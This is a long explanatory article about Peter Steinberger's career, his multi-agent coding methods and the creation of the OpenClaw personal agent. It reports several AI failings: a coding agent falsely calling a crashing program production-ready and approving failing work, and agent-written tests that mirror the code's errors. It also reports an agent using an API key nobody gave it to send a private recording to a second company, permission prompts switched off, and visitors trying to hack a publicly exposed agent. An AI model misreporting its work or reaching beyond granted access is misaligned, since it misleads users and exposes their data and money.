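PSPDFKit, meanwhile, was buying other companies. Its first purchase, the British firm Muhimbi, made software for converting and protecting documents in Microsoft's SharePoint and similar office systems. ORPALIS and Aquaforest followed later in 2022. The fourth was Integrify, whose product lets office staff set up forms and approval processes without programming. That deal was announced on 4 January 2024, according to the law firm Willkie (2024). Steinberger had aimed his marketing at programmers, but much of what the company now sold was for people who didn't write code.

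In *2024*, its review of the year, Nutrient admits that it had been more like a loose group of five companies than a single one. In October 2024 it gave all five the name Nutrient. Rhyne explains in the company's post on the change that he saw the products as building blocks that keep a business healthy, as nutrients do for a body.

Steinberger says he would have kept the old name, PSPDFKit, although he spent only about five minutes choosing it. It followed a habit of Objective-C programmers, who start the names in their code with a few letters to avoid clashes with other people's code. The "PS" presumably stands for Peter Steinberger.

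The company is now based in Raleigh, North Carolina, and has an office in Austria, according to Nutrient's *Transform your document experience today* (2024). Nutrient's undated company page lists 157 employees and 2,700 customers. The workforce is more than twice the 70 people Steinberger remembers from the time of the sale, though some must have come with the acquired firms. His figure for January 2026, "almost 200", is probably rounded up generously.

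Nutrient (2024) claimed in a press release headline that its revenue had tripled since the investment, which would be growth of about 44 per cent a year over three years. The release doesn't give the revenue, and the total presumably includes sales by the four companies Nutrient had bought, so the claim doesn't show how much Steinberger's original product grew. The number of people using the software, "nearly a billion" in 2021, is still nearly a billion on the company's later page, which suggests that the figure is a rough estimate.

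Roytburg writes that Steinberger's first version of OpenClaw would "eventually kill" the PDF product, but offers no evidence for this. A month after he wrote it, in December 2025, the company appointed a new finance chief and a new marketing chief, according to TechIntelPro's *Nutrient Strengthens Leadership with CRO, CFO & CMO Appointments* (2025). Insight still backed the company, and Rhyne was still chief executive.

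## His return in 2025: programming with AI agents

In April 2025 Steinberger returned to an old side project, an unfinished program for analysing Twitter activity. He had written it in Swift, Apple's programming language, but now thought it would work much better as a website. At PSPDFKit he had left web development to a colleague, so he was a beginner again and had to ask the meaning of "prop", a basic term in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. He hadn't used an AI coding tool before either. In the Pragmatic Engineer interview he calls that inexperience an advantage, because other programmers had tried the early tools while he was away and dismissed them.

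### The first experiment

He used a browser extension to turn his whole project into a 1.3 MB text file. He dragged the file into AI Studio, Google's website for trying its Gemini models, and typed "Write me a spec". Gemini produced a 400-line specification of what the program should do. He gave it to Claude Code and typed "Build".

He doesn't explain why he used two models, but size was probably the reason. An LLM can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A 1.3 MB file is very roughly 300,000 to 400,000 tokens. In *Just Talk To It*, a blog post from October 2025, Steinberger put Claude's usable window at 156,000 tokens, while Gemini could take about a million. The specification fitted easily in Claude's window, but using it meant that Claude Code worked from a summary of the old program.

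He kept telling Claude Code to continue while he did other things. It eventually described the program as "100% production-ready", but the program crashed when he started it.

In the first attempt, Claude Code had apparently assessed the program without observing it run, so its assessment was unreliable. Steinberger then connected it to a web browser so that it could open the site it was building. After a few more hours he had a Twitter login page and a program that, in his words, "did something". The program wasn't very good, but he saw where the technology was going.

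By October he was working alone on a web app of about 300,000 lines, presumably the Twitter tool, with a browser extension that collected Twitter data. In January 2026 he said the tool he had wanted still didn't exist because he had got sidetracked.

### Claude Code Anonymous

For months after the experiment, Steinberger had trouble sleeping. Orosz once messaged him at five in the morning, and Steinberger replied immediately because he was still up and wanted to try "just one more prompt". He compares the attraction to a slot machine, because a prompt might produce rubbish or something astonishing.

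He called people in this state the "black eye club", and with his old friend Orta Therox he started a meetup for them in London. As he explains in *Claude Code Anonymous*, speakers had about five minutes each, and nobody recorded the talks because some people found it hard to admit in public that they used AI. Speakers might begin by saying they were impressed when Claude Code found a bug or disappointed when it deleted a live database. More people applied than the venues could hold, so the organisers chose those who were building something and kept out anyone who only wanted to recruit or sell. Other groups started in Vienna, Berlin, Cologne, Delft and San Francisco.

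Steinberger used "Claude Code" in the name to mean any product of that kind, the way people use "Tupperware". An event page by Therox and Steinberger, *Agents Anonymous, London Chapter*, has "Claude Code" crossed out.

### Several agents at once

Steinberger calls his way of working agentic engineering. Willison defines the term as developing software with the help of coding agents. Steinberger also uses it to distinguish his work from "vibe coding", which usually means accepting whatever the AI produces without much thought. He told Fridman that he considers "vibe coding" a slur, though he admits to doing it himself after three in the morning and cleaning up the next day.

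In January 2026 Steinberger had between five and ten agents working on OpenClaw, each in its own window. One might be building a large feature while another explored an idea and two or three more fixed small bugs. He used several so that he could work with some while the others were busy. If an agent needed 20 minutes for a task and he needed three to discuss it and check the result, one agent would occupy him for only three minutes out of every 23, and he would need seven or eight to fill his time. He finds this more tiring than ordinary programming because he has to keep switching between problems.

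He starts each task by asking the agent to "discuss" or "give me options". The agent reads the code and makes suggestions, some of which he rejects, and it starts writing code only when he types "build". His instructions are short, often one or two sentences, and in October he estimated that at least half of them included a screenshot. An agent starts every session with no information about the project, so he tells it where to look. He has a fairly good idea of how long a task should take. If it takes much longer, he interrupts the agent and asks what is going on, since he may have explained something badly or the program's structure may make the change difficult.

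Most of the agents worked in the same folder and saved their changes straight to the main version of the program. To keep them from interfering with each other, he considered the "blast radius" of each change, meaning how many files it would touch. He could run several small changes at once, but not two large ones. He warned that this setup wouldn't suit a bigger team. Even working alone, he sometimes typed an instruction into the wrong window, and the agent spent 20 minutes trying to interpret a request about a different project.

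He also gave his agents a lot of freedom on his computer. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent two months running Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off, a setting Anthropic intended only for isolated systems without internet access. He relied on hourly backups and reported no accidents.

In October Steinberger was paying about $1,000 a month for five subscriptions. He thought the same use would cost five to ten times as much at developer prices, which are charged by the token. The difference probably explains a much larger figure in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, where a commenter called ossa-ma wrote that Steinberger had spent $51,000 on tokens in three months. Others repeated the figure, but it looks like what his use would have cost at developer prices, not what he paid.

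The same commenter estimated that the tokens had used 4.73 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough for 450 American homes for a year. That can't be right, because at ten cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity alone would have cost $473,000, about nine times the full price of the tokens. The estimate treats all of Steinberger's tokens as text that the model wrote, but a coding agent mostly reads.

Steinberger dismissed systems in which agents assign work to other agents. He thought they required people to plan everything in advance, while he needed to try a feature before he knew what he wanted. He later changed his mind, at least in part. As a guest in *The Golden Age of AI Engineering*, a conference talk by Embiricos and Huet (2026), he recommended better orchestration of agents over managing terminal windows by hand.

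### Closing the loop

Steinberger's most important rule is that an agent must be able to compile, run and test its own work, which he calls "closing the loop". He thinks LLMs are good at programming, but sometimes mediocre at creative writing, because code is easy to check. A computer can test whether a program runs, but there is no comparable test for a story.

His best example comes from January 2026, when OpenClaw's Mac app couldn't find the gateway, a part of OpenClaw that can run on another computer, although other code in the project could. Debugging a Mac app normally involves opening it, clicking around, changing the code and opening it again, which is slow for a person and awkward for an agent. Steinberger told Codex to build a command-line tool (CLI), a program that people or agents operate by typing commands. The tool ran the same connection code as the app, but without windows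 or buttons, so Codex could run it, read the output, change the code and try again.

After an hour, Codex reported a wrong setting and a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Steinberger didn't look at the corrected code, because he trusted the tests.

The method worked because the tool and the app shared the same code. If Codex had written a separate copy for the tool, it could have fixed the copy and left the app broken. Race conditions are among the harder faults to rule out this way, because they may not appear on every run and a small tool can have different timing from a full app. Testing the app itself several times would be a sensible last step.

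For problems connecting OpenClaw to different AI models, he had Codex write a larger test. The test installed the whole program in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same computer, then connected a real model and asked it to describe an image. Unlike a test of a single function, this checked that the installation, the connection and the model's reply all worked together.

Before new code went into the main version, the agents ran what they called the "gate", which checked the code for common mistakes, built the program and ran all its tests. Many projects run these checks on GitHub's servers, but Steinberger ran them on his own machine because he didn't want to wait ten minutes for the result. He admits that the main version sometimes "slips a little bit". He also says that his code is better now that agents write it, because he has to think from the start about how an agent will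 test each feature.

### From Claude Code to Codex

Steinberger switched his main tool from Claude Code to Codex in the early autumn of 2025. In a blog post apparently from 25 August, he called Claude Code his "main driver". In *Just Talk To It*, which Willison (2025) linked to on 14 October, he wrote that he had "completely moved" to Codex. He had attended a meeting of Claude Code Anonymous the night before.

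He preferred Codex mainly because it read more before writing anything. In his 28 December post *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, he writes that Codex sometimes read files in silence for 10 or 15 minutes. Claude Code started sooner but often missed part of the existing code, so he had to "fix the fix". In December he estimated that Codex could take four times as long as Claude Code on a comparable task, and in January he said ten times, but he still thought he was faster with Codex.

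Codex's long waits bothered him little because he had other agents to attend to. Someone working in a single window might reasonably have preferred Claude Code, and he says he understands why such people find Codex unbearable. He was also tired of Claude telling him that he was "absolutely right" and that a program was ready while its tests were failing.

*Entries for December 31, 2025* (2025) reports a similar impression, though neither developer measured the differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed more careful with complex systems but took about five times as long, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 seemed better at designing user interfaces.

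Steinberger did have one good before-and-after comparison of what agents could do. Earlier in 2025 he had tried to get them to rewrite part of VibeTunnel, his program for using a Mac's terminal from a web browser, in a language that needed less memory. They failed every time. In December he gave Codex a two-sentence instruction to convert that part to the programming language Zig, and after more than five hours it worked. His blog post says Codex did it in one go, though he told Fridman that he had to change one small detail afterwards. Fridman describes it as a conversion of the entire program, but Codex converted only that part.

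By February 2026 Steinberger was more even-handed. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Codex 5.3, he told Fridman that a skilled user could get good results from either, and that Opus sometimes found the more elegant solution. He had always preferred Opus for running OpenClaw because he found it more fun to talk to. He joined OpenAI that month, but he had been recommending Codex since October and had joked in December that he was writing a marketing pitch for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, so his comparison is mostly out of date.

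### "I ship code I don't read"

The Pragmatic Engineer episode took its title from Steinberger's admission in the December post, "most code I don't read". He told Orosz that he had once made 600 commits in a day. That is one every 96 seconds over 16 waking hours, so he couldn't have read them all.

He told Fridman that he reviews code that touches the database but skips the boring parts, such as button alignment or the many lines that only convert data from one form to another. He also watches the agents' output as it scrolls past and stops them if something looks ugly. In October, he spent about a fifth of his time on refactoring, which means tidying up code without changing what it does. The agents did this work too, looking for duplicated or unused code and splitting up files that had grown too large.

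Contributors to an open-source project send their changes as pull requests, which the maintainers can accept or reject. Steinberger told Fridman that he looks over this code because someone could have hidden something malicious in it. He cares less about its quality. He first asks Codex what problem the contributor was trying to solve, then discusses with it whether there is a better solution. He says he ends up rewriting every pull request.

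This is why he prefers "prompt requests". If someone wants a feature, they can describe it well and his agent will build it. If they have already written the code, he asks for the prompts they used, which show him how much thought went into it. Very few people sent them. He says reviewing a small correction takes ten times as long as telling Codex to fix the problem. But when his agent rewrites a contribution, the contributor's knowledge may be lost, especially if they tested their version on a computer or service that Steinberger doesn't have.

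In *Read the code*, the app developer Manton Reece (2026) disagrees with him. Reece reads all the code that AI writes for him and says that skimming it takes hardly any time. Another developer, Steve Troughton-Smith, expects people to stop reviewing AI-written code, just as they don't check what a compiler produces. Reece rejects the comparison. He argues that a compiler is deterministic, so the same source code always gives the same result, and that it never makes decisions about an app's design.

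The second half of his answer is stronger. An LLM that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would still have to fill in whatever the prompt left out. A compiler works from source code that specifies exactly what the program should do, while a prompt like "add a button to delete old messages" leaves out how old the messages should be.

Mario Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, would let agents write unimportant code freely but insists on reading every line of critical code. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he warns that agents repeat and compound their mistakes without learning from them, and that a programmer who has never read the code will struggle to repair it when the program breaks. Zechner is familiar with Steinberger's methods. Steinberger credits him with 291 commits to VibeTunnel and took the idea for OpenClaw's plug-in system from Pi.

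In principle the two are fairly close, since Steinberger also reads the parts he considers risky. But deciding which parts are risky is difficult in a program with access to a person's messages and files. An attacker may get in through code that looks boring, such as code that only passes on the text of an email. Orosz was impressed by Steinberger's methods but still advised his listeners to take them with a grain of salt because OpenClaw was a "YOLO project".

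### What tests miss

Steinberger wrote in October that AI is generally bad at writing good tests. If the same agent writes both the code and the test, it can make the same mistake in each. For example, a user might ask for code that deletes "old messages", meaning those more than a year old, and the agent might take this to mean more than 30 days old. The code would then delete eleven months of messages the user wanted to keep, and the test would pass because it checks for the same 30-day limit.

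Security is also hard to test. A normal test checks that something works, such as the right password opening an account, but an attacker looks for any other way in. A Hacker News commenter called jeeeb suspects that LLM training adds to the problem, because it is easy to reward a model for code that works and much harder to reward it for code that is secure and easy to maintain. Another user, mleo, replied that developers can reduce the risk by giving the agent smaller tasks and using automatic checks.

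Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source programmer who also worked on VibeTunnel, gave a similar warning even though AI had written more than 90 per cent of the code for one part of his new company's systems. He said agents make it easy to build systems that "appear to behave correctly" but whose behaviour when running is unclear (quoted in Willison, 2025). Steinberger had this problem with his Twitter tool, which worked but became very slow, and his agent couldn't find the cause. A single file with an unhelpful name told the database to do extra work whenever certain data arrived. He solved the problem by asking whether the program had any side effects. He could ask this without knowing the individual lines of code, but he had to know that databases can behave this way.

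Design has no such test. Lalit Maganti, another programmer Willison quotes, spent weeks following AI's lead on designs that seemed productive but then failed. He points out that code either passes its tests or doesn't, while programmers have argued for decades about what good design is.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure whether code that passes tests is also good enough to use. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38 per cent of the solutions passed the tests that people had written for those tasks, but none was ready to add to the project unchanged. Those that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, on things like missing tests and documentation. The sample is small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably the model Steinberger had used that April,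 was much weaker than those he was using by December.

Developers also find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them. Steinberger says Codex spent three hours on a change to OpenClaw that would have taken him two weeks, but he never made the change by hand to compare. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), also from METR, describes an experiment in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

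That result is now old. In February 2026, METR described a follow-up with newer tools, in which developers from the first experiment took about 18 per cent less time with AI. The uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. The real benefit may have been larger, because some developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Steinberger had practised almost every day for months and ran many agents at once, which neither experiment tested. His estimate could be roughly right, but the first experiment is a good reason not to accept it without evidence.

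### Tools for agents

Much of what Steinberger built in 2025 was for agents or people working with them. He and his colleagues made the first version of VibeTunnel in a day. He then worked on it for about two months, but stopped for the sake of his mental health when he noticed that he was programming on his phone while out with friends. Poltergeist rebuilt a program whenever someone saved a file, and VibeMeter, which he later archived, tracked the cost of AI tools. A program called oracle let a stuck agent send its question to GPT-5 Pro, a slower and more powerful model. His agents used it several times a day until GPT-5.2 came out, and then only a few times a week.

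Some commenters on Hacker News wondered what these tools were for, apart from making more tools. The question is fair for VibeMeter and oracle, which became less useful as the models improved, but the many small CLIs he wrote stayed useful longer.

He preferred CLIs to MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting LLMs to other software. An MCP connection puts a description of everything it can do into the model's context window, whether or not the model needs it. Steinberger said the description for GitHub's connection took up 23,000 tokens, about 15 per cent of what he considered Claude's usable space, and had originally taken nearly 50,000. An agent only has to know a CLI's name and can ask for instructions when it needs them. It can also filter the results. If a service returns 500 cities and the agent wants one, a second command can pick out that line before the model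 reads anything.

Steinberger's *Tachikoma* lists a new version of Peekaboo that had switched from MCP to a CLI. Peekaboo is his tool for letting agents see a Mac's screen. He then wrote CLIs for Google's services, his lights, his music and his bed, so by November 2025 an agent on his computer could already control much of his home.

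## OpenClaw: from a WhatsApp relay to a personal agent

Steinberger could only use these tools from his desk. The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes his account of a rainy day in November 2025 when he left some agents running and went to the kitchen for food. He wanted to check on the agents, but had no good way to send a prompt from his phone to his computer. VibeTunnel could show his terminal in a web browser, but he found it too limited for this. So he had an agent build a connection to WhatsApp, which took an hour.

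### An idea from the spring

He had wanted a personal agent for much longer. In April and May he imagined an assistant that would ask him how a meeting with a friend had gone, or mention that he hadn't texted Thomas for three weeks and that Thomas was in town. He tried out part of the idea at the time by giving his WhatsApp messages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could take in about a million tokens at once, and asking it questions such as "What makes this friendship meaningful?" He told Fridman that his friends got teary-eyed when he sent them the answers.

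Then he dropped the idea because he assumed all the big AI companies were working on it and the models of that summer weren't good enough. In November he was annoyed that it still didn't exist, so he "just prompted it into existence".

This makes the WhatsApp connection sound like the first step of a plan, which it probably wasn't. In the Pragmatic Engineer interview, as Versolexis transcribes it, he says he "just wanted to trigger stuff on my computer with WhatsApp". The project's own history fits this version better. Willison (2026) listed every change to the heading of its README, the page that introduces a project on GitHub. These are the main ones:

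| Date | Heading |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI (Twilio) |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS — WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents |
| 8 December 2025 | CLAWDIS — WhatsApp & Telegram Gateway for AI Agents |
| 19 December 2025 | CLAWDIS — Personal AI Assistant |
| 4 January 2026 | CLAWDBOT — Personal AI Assistant |

Steinberger took more than three weeks to start calling the project an assistant. Willison dated the first commit to 25 November in an earlier post, but his list includes one from 11:23 a.m. on 24 November.

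"CLAWDIS" combines Clawd, the lobster-themed name of Steinberger's own agent, with the TARDIS, the time machine in the television series *Doctor Who*, which stood for the program around the agent. The name is mistranscribed as "Claude's" in Fridman's transcript and "Claudius" in the other. Clawd was also a pun on Claude, and Anthropic's objection to it led to two more names in late January.

### The one-hour version

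The first version only passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code as an instruction and sent back the text of the answer. It was slow because Claude Code had to restart for every message. Steinberger spent a few more hours adding support for images, since he often gives agents a screenshot instead of a long explanation. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, his announcement of the final name, he calls it a "weekend project". This fits the one-hour story, because 24 November was a Monday and he may have built the first version over the weekend.

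Twilio, the company named in the first heading, sells access to messaging services. With Twilio, an agent has its own phone number. A day later, users could instead link their own WhatsApp account by scanning a QR code, as they would to use WhatsApp in a browser, and by that afternoon the heading no longer mentioned Twilio. The new method was easier to set up, but it also let the agent write to other people from its user's account.

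### A voice message in Marrakesh

Soon afterwards, Steinberger went to Marrakesh for a friend's birthday while his agent ran on a Mac Studio in London. The internet in Marrakesh was shaky, but WhatsApp works on a weak connection, and his phone only had to exchange short messages while the Mac did the work. He used the agent to translate, find places to go and text his friends.

One day he was in a hurry and recorded a question about a restaurant instead of typing it. He had only built support for text and images, so he was surprised to see the typing indicator appear, followed by an answer. He asked the agent how it had done that. By its own account, it had taken these steps:

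1. It had received a file with no ending such as ".mp3", so it examined the beginning of the file and found that it was Opus audio.
2. It converted the audio with FFmpeg, a free program for sound and video.
3. It wanted to use Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but Whisper wasn't installed on the Mac.
4. It found a key for OpenAI's paid services.
5. It sent the recording to OpenAI with curl, a standard CLI for transferring data, and got the text back.

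Steinberger says this was the moment that blew his mind. He hadn't programmed any of these steps, and he thought the last two were especially clever. Whisper can run on a user's own computer, but downloading the model first would have taken too long for someone waiting for a reply. He thinks models that learn to program well also become good at solving other problems.

The story comes from Steinberger's memory of the agent's explanation, and LLMs sometimes misdescribe what they have done. But the agent answered a spoken question, so it must have turned the speech into text somehow. Each step is also fairly ordinary, as programmers have published many examples of converting audio and sending it to OpenAI, and Claude had presumably learned from many of them. The agent was impressive because it recognised the problem and combined the steps without being told to.

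He told Orosz that the model was Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it on 24 November, the day of the first commit, so the voice message can't have been earlier.

The same story shows how much access the agent had. This kind of key is a password for programs, and anyone who has it can spend its owner's money. It was on the Mac for some other use, but the agent could read it. The cost was trivial, since OpenAI charged less than a cent per minute for transcription. But the model answering Steinberger's messages belonged to Anthropic, so the agent had now sent a private recording to a second company. Steinberger didn't mind, as it was only a question about a restaurant. Someone forwarding a voice message from a patient or a client might have minded very much, and the agent could have handled that recording the same way.

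The agent also had access to more than one computer. When Steinberger had to get up early in Morocco, the agent in London used SSH, a standard way to control another computer remotely, to connect to the MacBook he had with him. When he didn't respond to its messages, it turned on music. He called it "probably the most expensive alarm clock ever".

### What happens to a message

OpenClaw later replaced the simple relay with the gateway, a program that keeps running in the background. When Steinberger sees a poster for an event, for example, he sends his agent a picture of it and asks whether he should go.

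WhatsApp delivers the picture to the gateway on his computer. According to OpenClaw's architecture page, each computer has one gateway, and only the gateway opens a WhatsApp session. The gateway also connects to other chat apps, such as Telegram and Discord. The project strongly recommends giving it a list of the people whose messages it should accept.

OpenClaw then combines the picture and the question with the conversation so far, some files about the user and the agent, and a description of the available tools. It sends all this to the company whose LLM the user has chosen.

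The LLM can't open a calendar itself, so it returns a command, perhaps one that uses Steinberger's CLI for Google to list his appointments that evening. OpenClaw runs the command on his computer and sends the result back to the LLM, which may return another command to look up reviews. Once the LLM returns an ordinary answer, the gateway sends it to WhatsApp.

OpenClaw's documentation lists only a few core tools, mainly for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. The command tool makes the others almost unnecessary, because commands can do nearly anything a user can do on the computer. Commands start in the agent's own folder, called the workspace, but a workspace alone wouldn't have stopped the agent in Marrakesh from using a key that nobody had put in a folder for it. A sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, is optional.

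People in a chat often send a second message before they get an answer to the first. OpenClaw can hold the second message until the agent has finished, or add it to the next request to the LLM once the current commands have run. If the user has just written "Saturday, not Friday", the second method avoids a long answer about the wrong day. An LLM always produces some reply, even when people in a group chat are talking to each other, so Steinberger gave it what he calls "an option to shut up", a special piece of text to return when it has nothing to add.

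Steinberger wanted an assistant that ran on his own computer, "where the data is mine". Most users' files and conversations are stored on their own computers, but anything the agent reads to answer them also goes to the company that runs the LLM. For the poster, that would include the evening's appointments. Users can avoid this by running a model on their own machine. Steinberger says this works, but he recommends the latest and best models, and few people own a computer that could run them.

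### Memory and a "soul"

An LLM doesn't remember earlier conversations, so OpenClaw has to supply memories as text. According to OpenClaw's page on memory, it writes them to ordinary text files in the workspace, and "there is no hidden state". One file holds the user's preferences and relationships, and another holds lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw also keeps daily notes, but it normally loads only today's and yesterday's when the user starts a new conversation.

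Users can open the agent's memory files and correct them. If the agent has wrongly noted that someone is vegetarian, they can delete the line. But the agent loses anything it didn't write down, and every file it loads takes up space in the context window, so OpenClaw shortens large files. It also has a vector database, which can find notes by their meaning even if they use different words.

Steinberger, who compares the project to the factory-building game *Factorio*, told Fridman that this put his memory system at about level two or three. The final level would be continuous reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes through use. OpenClaw doesn't do this. Even after months of conversations, the model is unchanged and OpenClaw has only added to its notes.

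Other files define the agent's character. The earliest version was friendly and flattering, like Claude Code, and Steinberger felt that friends on WhatsApp don't talk like that. He told the agent how he wanted it to behave and had it write its own instructions and choose a name. He later turned this into a setup process for all users. The model reads in a temporary file that it has just been born, and it starts by asking who it is and who the user is. It uses the answers to write a file about the user, an identity file with its name and an emoji, and a file called SOUL.md with its values and tone. OpenClaw then deletes the temporary file.

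Fridman says that Anthropic's work on a constitution for Claude inspired the soul file. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, which changes the model, while SOUL.md is only text that OpenClaw gives the model at the start of a session. A user can rewrite it in a minute, and a different model may behave differently with the same file. In the soul file of Steinberger's own agent, the model wrote that it wouldn't remember writing the file, which is technically correct.

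Steinberger says that after this setup, people think they are talking to a friend they have created rather than to a GPT model. That probably made OpenClaw much more popular. It may also make people trust the agent more than they should, since a warmer tone doesn't make its answers more accurate.

### Skills and changes to its own code

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular task, often for using a CLI. OpenClaw at first gives the model only a short description of each skill. If the user asks to dim the lights, the model picks the skill for lights, reads its instructions and runs the right command. A hundred descriptions of 30 tokens each would take up 3,000 tokens, whereas a hundred complete sets of instructions could fill the context window. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and users can add others or have the agent write them.

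The agent can also change OpenClaw itself. Steinberger made sure that it had access to its own source code and documentation and could identify the model it was using, partly because this made debugging easier for him. When something broke, he would ask the agent which tools it had available and what error it was getting, then tell it to read the code and find the cause. Users could also ask for a new feature in the chat, and the agent would rewrite part of OpenClaw to add it. Steinberger says he hardly planned this and that "it just happened".

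For weeks, this was also how people set up OpenClaw. New users had no manual, so Steinberger told them to have a coding agent read the code and write the configuration. Agents had written most of OpenClaw, and he says they had named and arranged everything the way other agents would expect.

### The heartbeat

A chatbot waits for its user to write. Steinberger wanted OpenClaw to start conversations too, so he had it send the model a prompt every half hour. At first the prompt just said "surprise me". He calls this recurring prompt the heartbeat.

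OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), a page of instructions from 26 December, describes a more practical version. If nothing needs attention, the model has to reply with exactly "HEARTBEAT_OK". Otherwise it writes a message for the user. By 7 January the prompt had become more specific. The default wording in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) tells the model to read a file of standing instructions if there is one, consider unfinished tasks, and "checkup sometimes on your human" during the day.

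Some critics pointed out that this was only a cron job, a task run on a schedule. Steinberger agrees, but says that any idea sounds silly when reduced like that. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* also starts with a timer when it explains how an agent might do something at three in the morning while its user is asleep. The timer creates an event, the gateway queues it, the agent handles it like a message, and a tool carries out the model's decision. An ordinary cron job does the same thing every time, but here the model decides what to do.

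Steinberger's best example involves his shoulder operation. His model rarely used the heartbeat to message him, but it had information about the operation, and while he was in hospital it sent a message to check if he was okay. He thinks such messages are more likely when the conversation includes something important. That is a reasonable guess, but by January the standard prompt included an instruction to check on the user, so a message to someone in hospital was not very surprising.

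Heartbeats also cost money. If the files and conversation total 20,000 tokens, 48 heartbeats a day will use 960,000 tokens, mostly to produce the reply "HEARTBEAT_OK". Users can make heartbeats less frequent or switch them off.

### Why he preferred command-line tools to MCP

The agent could do so much in Marrakesh because Steinberger had spent months building CLIs. Programmers more often used MCP to connect an LLM to other services, and many shared his complaint about how much of the context window it used. Willison quotes an estimate by Geoffrey Huntley, another programmer, that GitHub's MCP connection added 93 tools and took up 55,000 tokens. Zechner (2025) points out in *MCP vs CLI* that GitHub already had a CLI that did the same things.

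Steinberger's example of the 500 cities concerns the data returned after a request. If each city's entry, with its country, population and coordinates, takes up 60 tokens, the full list is 30,000 tokens long. With MCP, the model receives all of it, even if the user only asked about Vienna. With a CLI, the model can pass the list to jq, a small program that picks out parts of structured data, and read only the 60 tokens it needs. The difference grows with each step of the conversation, because the model has to process the earlier text again. Over ten steps, the full list would account for 300,000 tokens, though many providers charge less for repeated text.

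The developer of an MCP connection can add a filter but has to think of it in advance, while CLIs can be combined in ways that nobody planned. Steinberger's other example is a weather service that returns temperature, wind, rain and much else. A model could write a short script that takes only the temperatures and returns a single number calculated from them. Models are also good at this kind of work because they learn from many examples of typed commands.

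He makes an exception for Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, because it has to keep track of which page is open between steps. He also wrote MCPorter, which turns an MCP connection into a CLI, so OpenClaw's users can still connect to services that offer only MCP.

In June 2026, however, Willison wrote that MCP's really valuable feature is that it can keep the login process outside the agent's context window. In Marrakesh, the agent had the OpenAI key itself and could have used it for anything the key allowed. A separate program that held the key and only transcribed recordings for the agent would have been safer, but Steinberger would have had to think of voice messages beforehand.

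He expects agents to make about 80 per cent of apps unnecessary. He sees no reason to open an app to control his bed when his agent can do it and already knows whether he is at home. But many apps are interfaces to a service that somebody else runs, and the agent still needs that service. Twitter, for example, nicely asked him to take down Bird, a CLI he wrote that used the site's internal interface, which he admits was "not very allowed". He argues that his agent can still read tweets, only more slowly, by opening the website in a browser. That may be true, as he has watched his agent click an "I'm not a robot" button.

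### From 100 stars to 247,000

Friends who saw Steinberger use OpenClaw wanted it too, but when he first wrote about it on Twitter, the response was muted. He thinks people had to experience it to understand it.

A contributor known as Shadow sent a pull request to add support for the chat service Discord. Steinberger wasn't sure that it belonged in a program for WhatsApp, but he accepted it because it would let him show his agent to strangers without giving them his phone number. In January he put the agent on a public Discord server with full access to his computer. His only protection was an instruction telling it to listen to nobody else. Visitors watched it check his cameras, play music and help him build OpenClaw, and some of them tried to hack it. The demonstration suggests how little attention he was paying to security at the time, and researchers soon found more serious problems.

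Steinberger says the first video by a well-known fan appeared on 1 January. He told Orosz that OpenClaw then went from about 100 GitHub stars to 3,300 in a week. When it got its current name on 30 January, it had more than 100,000 stars, and its website had drawn two million visitors in a single week. Willison counted 196,000 stars on 15 February, and by 2 March there were 247,000.

OpenClaw grew fastest around the end of January and the beginning of February. It gained about 6,000 stars a day between 30 January and 15 February. Over the next two weeks it gained about 3,400 a day, which was still more per day than in its first big week.

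By 2 March people had also made 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code in their own GitHub accounts. Forking takes slightly more interest than adding a star, but many people never use their forks, so the number of forks doesn't show how many people ran OpenClaw either.

AI.com, whose founder had bought the domain for $70 million, ran a Super Bowl commercial and advertised itself as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username, and he thought it looked like vaporware, a product that doesn't exist.

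Evidence about ordinary users is mostly anecdotal. Steinberger set OpenClaw up for a friend in Austria who isn't a programmer, and paid for a Claude subscription of around $100 a month. Within days the friend had built some small tools and moved to a $200 plan. Anthropic then blocked the friend because its rules didn't allow this use of the subscription, and he switched to a $10 plan from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Other users wrote to Steinberger that OpenClaw collected invoices for their small business or helped their disabled daughter do more on her own. These stories are encouraging, but people who gave up on OpenClaw quickly are less likely to write to him.

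### One developer and 600 contributors

Steinberger made more than 6,600 commits in January, according to Orosz's episode notes on Mofibo, an audiobook and podcast service. They quote him as saying it might look like the work of a company but is really "one dude sitting at home having fun". The notes date from 28 January, so he averaged about 235 commits a day. OpenClaw had 10,000 commits in total by mid-February. His January commits would make up about two thirds of these if they were all for OpenClaw, but some may have been for other projects.

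He did most of the main development himself, deciding what to build and directing the agents that wrote it. Codex produced most of the code. By late January he had merged about 500 pull requests. Some came from people who had never written software before, and he admits that their inexperience showed. He still considers every first pull request "a win for our society", however bad it is. Shadow helped him with much more than Discord, and another contributor sent a phone-call module that let the agent ring a restaurant and book a table.

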